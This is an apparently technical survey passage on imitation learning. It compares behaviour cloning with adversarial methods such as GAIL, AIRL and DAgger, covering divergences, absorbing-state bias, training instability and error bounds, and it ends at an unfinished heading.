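# Adversarial imitation learning versus behaviour cloning: performance and the cost of environment interaction

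## Learning from demonstrations and what it costs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to carry out a task from recordings of an expert doing it. A common test case is a simulated walker, a flat two-legged figure with a motor at each joint. An expert controller walks the figure forward without falling in a few recorded runs. The recordings include the position and speed of the joints at each moment and the forces the expert applied in response, but no score. The learner must use these runs to produce a controller that walks as well as the expert's.

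The two dominant families of methods are behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation learning. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network on the recordings to predict the expert's action. Adversarial imitation learning runs a new controller in the simulator and adjusts it by trial and error until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the expert's. Adversarial methods can work from very few recordings, but they may run the simulator for millions of steps, while cloning does not use it at all during training.

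*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to explain why one might learn without a score. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could write down how much weight to give each. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Replaying one recorded drive would not help, though, because the traffic differs every time.

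### States, policies and the imitation gap

At each step the learner observes a state s (for the walker, the joint positions and speeds) and picks an action a (the forces). A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of picking action a in state s. An episode lasts H steps, and H is called the horizon. An expert trajectory is a record of the expert's states and actions over one episode.

The task also has a reward r(s,a), a number for each step, and the sum of these numbers over an episode is the return. The learner never sees the reward. The experimenter usually does: Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, first trained their experts on the simulator's built-in score, then hid the score from the imitator and brought it back to grade the result. The grade is the imitation gap,

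V(π_E) − V(π),

where V is the expected return, π_E the expert's policy and π the learner's. The gap is relative to the expert. A perfect copy of a clumsy walker has a gap of zero.

One more quantity does most of the work in adversarial imitation. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a) is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy produces when it runs in the environment. For an episode of H steps it is the average, over the steps, of the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a. Ho and Ermon use a version for endless episodes, in which a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keep a separate distribution for each step. The idea is the same in all three, and for a reward that does not change from step to step it lets one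 write the imitation gap as

H × Σ [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)] r(s,a),

with the sum running over all state-action pairs. If the two distributions agree, every term is zero, whatever the reward was. So a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure closes the gap without ever finding out what the expert was after.

### The behaviour cloning loss

Behaviour cloning takes a more direct route. For each recorded pair (s,a), it charges the policy a loss of

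−log π(a|s),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. With natural logarithms, a policy that gives that action a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1. At 0.5 it pays 0.7, and at 0.01 it pays 4.6, so confident disagreement is expensive. Training breaks the trajectories up into single pairs, shuffles them, and adjusts the network in small batches to bring the average loss down. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual form for continuous actions such as motor forces, which is the squared distance between the predicted action and the expert's. This is the same loss in disguise: if the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around its predicted action, the negative logarithm equals the squared distance up to constants.

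Cloning needs no environment because its objective can be computed from the demonstrations alone. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for moving from each state to the next. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they can be dropped when finding the parameters that fit best. This leaves the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. Santana reaches the same sum by assuming that the pairs are independent, but that assumption is false for consecutive moments of a walk, and the derivation above does not need it.

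### Covariate shift

A cloned policy runs into trouble when it starts acting, because it was trained on states from the expert's runs but now meets states that depend partly on its own earlier actions. Statisticians call this change in the input distribution covariate shift.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that supervised learning minimises a policy's average error over the states the expert visits, whereas the goal is to minimise it over the states the policy itself visits. This mismatch arises in control because a wrong action changes the states that follow, which violates the usual assumption that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Ordinary supervised learning avoids the problem because, for example, a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next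 photograph.

If the cloned walker makes a noticeable slip on 1% of steps, which would be an excellent score on held-out recordings, the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is 63%, assuming slips are independent. After a slip, the figure may be leaning further forward than the expert ever did. No recorded pair covers that posture, so the network has to extrapolate, and a bad action takes the figure even further from the data. This problem, called compounding error, also affected ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in the late 1980s to steer a van using recordings of human driving. Good drivers stay on the road, so the recordings held almost no examples of getting back onto it.

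According to Santana, the first error can occur because the network is too small to represent the expert's behaviour, because there are too few demonstrations, or because sensors and motors add noise and delay. He also lists imperfect demonstrations, but these are a separate problem because even a perfect copy would have the expert's faults, while covariate shift concerns how far the copy departs from the expert.

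How much harm follows depends on the task. A walker that can regain its balance loses a little reward, while one that falls loses the rest of the episode. In the worst case the number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon, though cloning with the logarithmic loss can escape this under conditions that Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

### Three budgets

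The obvious remedy is to train on the states that the learner itself reaches, and that costs something. An imitation method can draw on three resources:

- expert trajectories, which someone records before training starts;
- environment interaction, meaning steps that the learner runs in the environment or simulator during training, without seeing the reward;
- expert queries, meaning requests for the expert's action in a state that the learner has reached.

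*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods by the last two, which groups the main methods as follows.

| Method | Expert trajectories | Environment interaction | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | None | None |
| Adversarial imitation learning | Yes, sometimes very few | Yes, often a great deal | None |
| DAgger | Yes, to start with | Yes | Yes, for the states it visits |

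Queries without interaction would make little sense, because the learner needs the environment to reach the states it would ask about.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to address covariate shift. The learner first trains by behaviour cloning, then runs its policy and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. Repeating this process gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. In the early rounds, when the policy is poor, the expert can take control at randomly chosen steps, with a probability that shrinks each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule often worked best, in which the expert has full control in the first round and only labels states after that.

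DAgger beat behaviour cloning on both a 3D racing game, with a human expert, and *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning algorithm as the expert. Querying a person takes much more effort than querying a planner, which can run unattended for hours. Twenty rounds of 1,000 steps each would require a person to give the correct steering for 20,000 situations created by the learner's bad driving.

Adversarial imitation learning needs less from the expert but more interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon note that their method explores at random to find which actions bring its occupancy measure closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger can query the expert. Their method needed about as many environment samples as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward. It therefore saved no interaction over ordinary reinforcement learning, but it worked without a reward and with few demonstrations.

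The resources needed for a step of interaction vary even more than those needed for a query. Interaction in a simulator takes computing time. On a physical robot, it takes hours of supervised running, causes wear, and risks a half-trained policy breaking something. A method well worth using on the simulated walker may therefore be impractical on a real one.

### What "online" means

The literature has no settled word for these budgets, and "online" causes the most confusion. Foster and colleagues call a method online if it queries the expert in states the learner reaches, as DAgger does. Xu and colleagues call adversarial imitation online because it interacts with the environment, which doesn't require an expert to be present. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) follow this second usage in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and their table of earlier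 results lists demonstrations and interactions in separate columns. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) also mark a method online if it trains by direct interaction, which covers six of the seven adversarial methods on their list. Ross and colleagues use "online learning" in their title in a third sense, to mean a branch of learning theory in which losses arrive one round at a time.

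Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, online imitation cannot improve on behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. The online methods in this comparison query an expert, so the result does not cover GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning, Ho and Ermon's method).

"Offline" is used a little more consistently. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) uses it only for a learner that has the expert's dataset but no knowledge of how the environment behaves and no way to run in it. But *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021) describes an "offline GAIL" that uses a second dataset, in addition to the demonstrations, instead of interaction. This dataset is a fourth resource that somebody has to collect. It is safer to name the resource a method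 needs, such as expert queries or environment interaction.

### Three ideas behind adversarial imitation

The environment interaction is needed for reinforcement learning, which searches for a policy with a high expected return by trial and error. It runs the current policy, records the states, actions and rewards, and makes the actions that turned out well more probable. Many algorithms also estimate a Q-function, Q(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has produced, so each update requires new steps in the environment. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Ho and Ermon used, is on-policy and also limits how far each update can move the policy. Off-policy algorithms reuse old data, so they tend to need fewer new steps.

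Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then produce a policy for that reward. The answer is never unique, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstrations. Maximum-entropy methods deal with this by modelling the expert as somewhat random, with better actions more likely than worse ones. Another difficulty is that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms must solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each reward they try, to find out what behaviour it leads to, before they can correct it and try again.

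Generative adversarial networks came from work on images. A generator network produces samples, and a discriminator network learns to classify samples as real or generated. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. When classification is no better than chance, the generated distribution matches the real one. Ho and Ermon replaced the generator with a policy and the images with state-action pairs. Here D(s,a) is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the expert (their paper uses the opposite convention). An image generator can learn by backpropagating the discriminator's error through the image. In imitation learning, the states come from a simulator whose workings the algorithm treats as unknown, so the policy has to learn by reinforcement learning, using a reward derived from the discriminator's output.

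### Origins in apprenticeship learning

The aim of matching distributions predates adversarial networks. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane". The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature over an episode. So if the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected return is within ε of the expert's for every admissible set of weights. The learner does not need to find the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may not recover them.

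Their procedure alternates between two steps. The first finds the weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the widest margin. The second uses reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights. The loop stops when the margin falls below ε. How many demonstrations are enough depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which may help explain how such methods can work with little expert data.

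In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire recast the problem as a game in which one player picks the policy and an opponent picks the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert. Xu and colleagues trace adversarial imitation to these two papers. In adversarial imitation, too, one side searches for a reward that separates the learner from the expert, and the other removes the difference.

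Both papers mostly ignored how much interaction with the environment learning requires. Li and colleagues point out that this early work assumed either that the learner knew the environment's transition probabilities or that it had data covering the environment well. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiments, an exact solver did the reinforcement learning, so finding a new policy took only computation. The other limitation was that someone had to choose the features by hand. Ho and Ermon observe that if no weighting of the chosen features explains the expert's behaviour, a policy can do well on all of them and still not imitate the expert. They instead had a neural network learn from the data how to compare the policy with the expert, in environments where the learner has to act to find out what its actions do.

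## How generative adversarial imitation learning works

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, and their derivation explains why a classifier's output can serve as a reward. They used costs, which a learner tries to minimize. The account below uses rewards instead, which only flips the signs.

### From a learned reward to a distance between distributions

The derivation starts from inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon asked which policy this two-stage procedure produces, and whether one could get that policy without the first stage.

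The first stage searches for a reward under which the expert does well and other policies do badly. The score of a candidate reward r is the expert's return under r, minus the best result any policy π could achieve under r, minus a penalty ψ(r). A policy's result is its return plus a bonus for its entropy, ent(π), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Maximum-entropy methods use this bonus to allow for a somewhat random expert. The penalty, called the regulariser, is necessary because a reward that can take any value at any state-action pair will overfit a finite set of demonstrations.

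Returns are sums over occupancy measures, so both stages work on a single expression:

Σ [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)] r(s,a) − ent(π) − ψ(r).

Inverse reinforcement learning chooses r to make this sum large, and reinforcement learning chooses π to make it small. If r were the true reward, the sum would equal the learner's imitation gap, up to a constant factor.

The two-stage procedure chooses the reward first and then a policy to suit it. Ho and Ermon proved that the order makes no difference here, because this expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward, and the occupancy measures that policies can produce form a convex set. The main constraint on these measures is linear and requires the time a policy spends in a state to match how often it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Each of these measures also corresponds to exactly one policy, found by dividing ρ(s,a)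 by its total over all actions in s.

So let the policy move first. The best reply in r then depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. Its value is a convex function of that difference, known as the convex conjugate of ψ and written ψ*. The two stages together therefore produce the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − ent(π).

Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, a problem in which the reward no longer appears. The regulariser determines how closeness is measured.

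### Choosing the regulariser

Suppose ψ is constant, so that it penalises every reward function equally. If the learner visits some state-action pair less often than the expert does, raising the reward on that pair can make the expression arbitrarily large. The learner can prevent this only by matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

In theory, exact matching gives perfect imitation, but the learner can only estimate ρ_E from recordings. The smallest datasets for most of Ho and Ermon's walking tasks held four trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. In a continuous state space, the density estimated from about 200 pairs is zero almost everywhere, so exact matching would rule out every posture not in the recordings. It would also impose a separate constraint for every state-action pair, which is unworkable in a large environment.

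At the other extreme, ψ can be zero for weighted sums of hand-picked features and infinite for every other reward. This gives Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning with an entropy bonus, which works in large environments but performs only as well as its features allow.

Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows any positive reward and charges for it according to the expert's data. Every positive reward can take the form r = −log(1−D) for some D between 0 and 1. The penalty is then the average, over the expert's pairs, of

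−log D − log(1−D),

which is lowest at D = 0.5 and grows without limit as D approaches 0 or 1. When one puts this into the expression, the terms in log(1−D) that carry the weight ρ_E cancel. What remains is

Σ ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ ρ_π(s,a) log(1−D(s,a)),

maximised over D. This is the usual training objective for a classifier that separates expert pairs from learner pairs. The search for a worst-case reward has turned into the training of a discriminator.

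For a fixed policy, the ideal discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / [ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)].

With this D the objective equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, minus 2 log 2. The definition rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when p and q are the same. The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the midpoint of two distributions and averages the KL divergence from each of them to it. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap at all. (Ho and Ermon's version adds the two KL terms without halving.)

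GAIL therefore minimises a Jensen-Shannon divergence minus λ times the entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) explains that a small divergence limits how far the learner's return can fall below the expert's, whatever the expert's reward function. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the imitation gap is at most H/2 times the sum of the absolute differences between the occupancy measures, and that sum is small whenever the Jensen-Shannon divergence is small.

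### The training loop

The algorithm uses estimates from samples because ρ_π can't be computed for a large environment whose dynamics are unknown. It starts with the expert's recordings and two untrained networks, then repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs. *This line consumes the environment steps.*
2. Update the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
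3. Compute the reward −log(1−D) for each of the learner's pairs.
4. Take a reinforcement learning step on the policy to raise its expected return under that reward.

Ho and Ermon updated the discriminator with one gradient step and the policy with one TRPO step per round. They ran 500 rounds of 50,000 environment steps for the simulated walker, or 25 million steps, and 75 million steps for a 3D humanoid. Santana's more recent version passes over the discriminator's data several times per round. It also collects a separate batch for the policy update by running the policy again, whereas Ho and Ermon used one batch for both networks.

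The discriminator trains on 200 expert pairs and 50,000 learner pairs. Ho and Ermon average the loss over each set separately, so both sets carry equal weight. Pooling the pairs without reweighting would push the discriminator's output, D, towards zero almost everywhere, simply because nearly every example comes from the learner.

Behaviour cloning can train on the same recordings repeatedly because the expert's distribution is fixed. GAIL compares that distribution with the learner's, which changes with every policy update. The discriminator then needs samples from the new distribution. The policy update needs them too, because its gradient is an average over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits, each weighted by the return that follows. GAIL can only collect these samples by running the current policy in the environment. Off-policy versions reuse old samples as an approximation,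 which saves many environment steps.

### A worked example

Suppose the expert's density at some state-action pair is 0.3 and the learner's is 0.1. The ideal discriminator gives D = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and the reward is −log(0.25), about 1.39. At a second pair, the expert's density is 0.1 and the learner's is 0.4, so D = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and the reward is −log(0.8), about 0.22. The policy step will make the first pair more common and the second less common, which moves the learner's density toward the expert's at both.

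Suppose the policy update goes too far, and the learner's density at the first pair jumps from 0.1 to 0.6. The ideal D there falls to 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the reward falls to 0.41. A learner still using the old reward of 1.39 would keep increasing its visits to a pair that it already visits twice as often as the expert. More generally, Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that the discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid. Convergence guarantees for adversarial methods therefore assume small policy updates. TRPO helps by limiting how far the policy can move in one update, but smaller updates mean more rounds, each with its own environment steps.

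### Other rewards and their divergences

There are several ways to turn D into a reward, and each brings the learner closer to the expert in a different sense. Two of these senses come from the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The forward KL divergence, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), is large when the learner neglects something the expert does. The reverse KL divergence, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), is large when the learner does something the expert doesn't. The table gives the values of four rewards at the two pairs from the example and at a pair that the learner and the expert visit equally often.

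| Reward | D = 0.75 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.2 | Associated divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D), as in GAIL | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.22 | Jensen-Shannon |
| log D | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.61 | Reverse KL minus twice Jensen-Shannon |
| log D − log(1−D), as in AIRL | 1.10 | 0 | −1.39 | Reverse KL |
| FAIRL | −3.30 | 0 | 0.35 | Forward KL |

AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) is a 2017 method by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine. With an ideal discriminator, its reward equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and learner's densities over state-action pairs. The average of this reward over the learner's own pairs is the negative reverse KL divergence.

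The entry for log D comes from work on images, where generators often train on this form. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) derives it for an ideal discriminator. The difference equals twice the KL divergence from the midpoint distribution to the expert's, so it still reaches zero only when learner and expert match, even though the subtracted term alone would push the distributions apart.

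Papers differ on which of these rewards GAIL uses. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives it as log D, where D is the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use log D as a cost, but their D is the probability that the pair came from the learner, so their reward in the convention used here is −log(1−D).

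Ghasemipour and colleagues also introduced FAIRL, the forward-KL counterpart of AIRL. If h is the AIRL reward, the FAIRL reward is −h·exp(h). Its average over the learner's pairs is the negative of the forward KL divergence, so maximising it should bring the distributions together. But the table shows that the reward is strongly negative where the learner visits too seldom and slightly positive where it visits too often, so a policy step on these numbers would move the learner away from the expert. This happens because the reward changes with the policy, and a policy step that treats the reward as fixed ignores that change. For the other three rewards, the ignored part is zero. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the effect as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards, and FAIRL did well in their tests. It did much worse than the other three rewards in *What Matters for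 Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, which compared design choices over more than 500,000 training runs. The exponential term may be the cause, since limiting the size of the rewards helped FAIRL considerably.

All of these divergences are f-divergences, meaning they have the form Σ ρ_π f(ρ_E/ρ_π) for some convex function f, though the log D combination is not a textbook example. A trained network can estimate any f-divergence from samples, much as the discriminator does for Jensen-Shannon. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents GAIL and AIRL as two choices of f within a single minimax problem.

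Orsini and colleagues found that the AIRL reward worked best when the expert was itself a trained policy, while −log(1−D) worked better with human demonstrations. They guess that this is because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded. A person may pause to think, or finish early in a way the learner cannot, so an exact match may be impossible. An objective with a finite penalty for each mismatch should work better in that case. They had human data for only two tasks.

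### Survival bias and absorbing states

The link between rewards and divergences holds only if all episodes have the same length. In many tasks they don't. For example, a walker's episode ends when it falls, and a navigation episode ends at the goal. Standard implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, so the sign of the reward matters as much as how it ranks behaviours.

The reward −log(1−D) is always positive. In the worked example, the learner receives 0.22 per step even on the pair it overuses. Twenty extra steps on that pair add about 4.5 to the return, more than three times the reward for a single step on the underused pair. A policy can therefore raise its return just by prolonging the episode.

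When the reward is log D, every step has a negative reward. Even a perfect imitator, for which D is 0.5 everywhere, receives −0.69 per step, or −69 over 100 steps. A walker that falls immediately might end the episode after one step with D = 0.01, for a total of −4.6, which is a much better score than the perfect imitator's.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first bias with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator for this learner gives a reward of 0.69 for each move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the move to the goal, and nothing for the move back, which the expert never makes. Without discounting, the expert's route earns 1.79 and the looping route earns 2.48. Each further loop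 would add 0.69. The looping route still earns more with the common discount factor of 0.99.

AIRL's reward can take either sign, but early in training most rewards are negative because the discriminator easily tells an untrained policy from the expert. The policy therefore learns to end the episode early.

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues propose no longer treating the end of an episode as worth zero. After the last step, the learner enters an absorbing state, an artificial state that it can never leave. Their implementation adds one number to the state description, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. They add absorbing states to both the expert's and the learner's trajectories, so the discriminator learns a reward for having finished. It can then classify finishing early as expert behaviour if the expert does so, and the state after a fall as the learner's if the expert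 never falls.

Padding both routes in the loop example to six steps shows the effect. The expert's route is in the absorbing state for four of those steps and the loop for two, so D there is two thirds and the reward is 1.10 per step. The move from 1 to 2 now earns 0.41 and the move to the goal earns 0.69. The total reward is 5.49 for the expert's route and 3.70 for the loop, so looping no longer gives more reward.

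This bias affects how to read published results. On a task scored mostly on staying upright, a positive reward helps even if the discriminator has learned nothing about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to attribute a policy's performance to the learned reward. Orsini and colleagues tested this on tasks with variable-length episodes. Without absorbing states, −log(1−D) did much better than the alternatives, but adding absorbing states removed its advantage. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitation.

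### What cloning and GAIL each match

Any occupancy measure is the product of the distribution of states and the distribution of actions in each state, ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s) π(a|s). Ghasemipour and colleagues use this factorisation to compare the objectives.

| Method | What it minimises | States it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | KL divergence from the expert's action distribution to the learner's | The expert's |
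| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence between the joint distributions of states and actions | The expert's and the learner's |

Cloning suffers from covariate shift because its objective leaves out the states the learner itself reaches. GAIL's objective includes them, and later rewards teach the learner to recover from unfamiliar ones. In a posture the expert never takes, an ideal discriminator gives D = 0 for every action, so no action earns an immediate reward. Suppose one action returns the walker to a normal stride, where D is around 0.5, for the remaining 50 steps, while another lets it fall. The first leads to a return of about 35, and the second earns nothing more. Reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it, so the policy learns to recover even though no demonstration shows how. It has to find the recovery by trial and error, which accounts for some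 of the environment steps GAIL needs.

A cloned policy with zero loss matches the expert's states as well as its actions. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that minimising the cloning loss also minimises the forward KL divergence between whole trajectories, because the environment's probabilities cancel. They prove that a divergence between trajectories is never smaller than the same divergence between average state-action distributions. The two methods therefore have the same ideal solution, but their results differ when data are scarce and the match is imperfect. For episodes of H steps, the trajectory divergence is H times the average divergence per step, so a small error per step guarantees less as episodes get longer.

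Cloning and the common adversarial methods also use different divergences, which could explain the difference in performance. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to test whether the gain comes from the divergence or from matching the expert's states. FAIRL uses the same forward KL divergence as cloning but applies it to states and actions jointly. With 32 demonstrations of a simulated walker, cloning scored 726, AIRL 4,433, FAIRL 4,807 and DAgger 4,874. The researchers concluded that matching the states accounts for most of the gain.

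The conclusion is plausible, and DAgger's score supports it, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. FAIRL's policy steps don't follow the forward KL divergence, for the reason given above. Cloning also scored higher with 4 demonstrations (1,804) than with 32, which suggests a noisy or poorly tuned baseline. The demonstrations included only every 20th step, a common practice that makes the task harder.

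### Where training goes wrong

The best-known problem is an overconfident discriminator. The policy can learn from the reward only if the reward varies among the learner's own actions. If the discriminator's output D is 0.001 for a bad action and 0.004 for a somewhat better one, −log(1−D) gives rewards of about 0.001 and 0.004, and noise will hide the difference. With log D, the same actions get −6.9 and −5.5, which differ enough to be useful. Researchers switched to log D for training image generators for much the same reason.

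The problem is partly inherent in the method. Arjovsky and Bottou proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that a perfect discriminator exists whenever the real and generated samples lie on thin surfaces that barely intersect, as images do in the space of all possible pixels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then stays at its maximum, however close the surfaces are. When they trained a fresh discriminator against a fixed image generator, it sometimes became perfectly accurate in under 50 steps. The effect on an image generator is more direct, because it learns from the discriminator's gradient, which vanishes. A policy receives only the reward values, but these are no more useful if they are zero everywhere. With 200 expert pairs, a discriminator can also memorise the data.

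The usual remedy is to weaken the discriminator. Orsini and colleagues compared several ways to do this and found that standard tools such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) often worked about as well as those designed for adversarial training. Regularisation was unnecessary on their four easiest tasks but helped on harder ones, and more of it was needed when the demonstrations came from humans. Without regularisation inside the network, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate more than 100 times lower than the policy's.

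Instability is harder to fix, because neither network has a fixed target. Improving the policy makes the discriminator out of date, and updating the discriminator changes the policy's reward. Arenz and Neumann add that density ratios are hard to estimate in regions that neither the expert nor the current policy visits, which is where a changing policy may go next. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, ran into numerical instability when they tried other f-divergences on demonstrations without recorded actions, and had to reformulate the discriminator's objective. Ke and colleagues found that both GAIL and their reverse-KL method got stuck on simulated control tasks. They got reliable results by mixing 20% of the true reward into the learned one, which is possible in an experiment but not in real imitation learning,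 where the true reward isn't available.

Another problem arises when the expert has several ways of doing the task. Ke and colleagues describe a driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A cloned policy whose actions follow a single bell curve averages the two and drives into the obstacle. The forward KL divergence encourages this because it becomes infinite if the learner never does something the expert does. The reverse KL divergence heavily penalises driving where the expert never drives, so the learner settles on one side and ignores the other. This mode collapse is the safer error here, but it would be a drawback when animating a crowd, for example, if the
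 goal were to reproduce the expert's full variety of gaits.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between the forward and reverse KL divergences, and it can favour either covering all of the expert's behaviour or settling on part of it. In Ke and colleagues' smallest test, an expert chose actions a and b equally often and never chose c. The learner could always choose a, always choose b, or mix all three. The forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences both favoured the mixture, even though it included c, while the reverse KL divergence favoured a single action. The form of the reward also matters. *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) compares the gradients of the two forms for image generators and concludes that the original one, the counterpart of −log(1−D), is better at finding missing modes than log D, as long as its gradient doesn't vanish. An overconfident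 discriminator makes it vanish, so the reward that better preserves the expert's variety is also the first to stop working when the discriminator is strong.

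## Theory of performance and how errors grow with task length

In a task of H steps that pays 1 for every step before the first mistake and nothing afterwards, an expert who never errs earns H. A learner that errs independently on 1% of steps earns the reward for step h only if it has made no mistake through that step, which has probability 0.99^h. Summing these probabilities gives an expected total of about 63 when H = 100 and about 99 when H = 1,000, so the 900 extra steps add only about 36.

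The imitation gap in this task is about 0.5 at H = 10, 37 at H = 100 and 901 at H = 1,000. Between 10 and 100 steps it grows by a factor of about 70, not far from the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give, because a longer episode offers more chances to fail and more reward to lose after failing. The growth then slows because the gap cannot exceed H. Much of the theory of imitation learning concerns which learners suffer from quadratic growth and how many expert trajectories are needed to keep the gap small.

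### Classical bounds for cloning and matching

The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning has a short derivation. Suppose the expert is deterministic and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Now run the learner and the expert side by side, with the same random events in the environment. They stay together until the learner's first error. The chance of an error somewhere in the episode is at most εH, the sum of the chances at each step, and an episode with an error loses at most H. So

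V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ εH².

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published this result in 2010. Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state environment where the gap does grow this fast. In the opening task, the bound is 100 at H = 100, while the true gap is 37. The bound is loose partly because it counts every error as losing the full H, although an error halfway through can lose only the second half.

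For distribution matching, the performance gap is at most dH, where d is the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures (half the sum of their absolute differences). For a fixed d, this bound grows only linearly with H.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a quadratic bound for behaviour cloning and a linear one for adversarial imitation. Both apply to infinite discounted episodes, where 1/(1−γ) serves as the horizon (100 steps if γ = 0.99). If the KL divergence between the expert's and the clone's action distributions averages at most ε over the expert's states, the performance gap is at most 2√2·R√ε/(1−γ)², where R is the largest absolute reward. If GAIL or a related f-divergence method reduces the divergence between the expert's and the imitator's occupancy measures to ε, the gap is of order √ε/(1−γ). Swamy and colleagues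 (2021) also derived a linear bound for a class of adversarial methods.

This comparison is limited because the two bounds start from different kinds of error. At H = 1,000, the learner in the opening task has an error rate of 0.01 but an occupancy distance of 0.90, since it spends about 90% of the episode in a state of failure. The linear bound then gives a gap of 901, which is exactly right but still large. To bring the distance down to 0.01, the learner would have to cut its error rate to about 0.00002. So GAIL's objective tracks the return more closely than the cloning loss does, but it is harder to make small. Xu, Li and Yu caution that their result doesn't make GAIL better overall.

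Both bounds also assume that the true error is known, which in effect requires unlimited expert data. Even then, the cloning bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the performance gap cannot exceed 200, but the bound falls below 200 only when the average KL divergence is under 0.00005. Xu, Li and Yu also studied GAIL with a finite sample and found a trade-off in the choice of discriminator. A simple discriminator needs less data to estimate the distance reliably, but it may fail to detect differences that matter for the reward.

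### What a limited number of demonstrations allows

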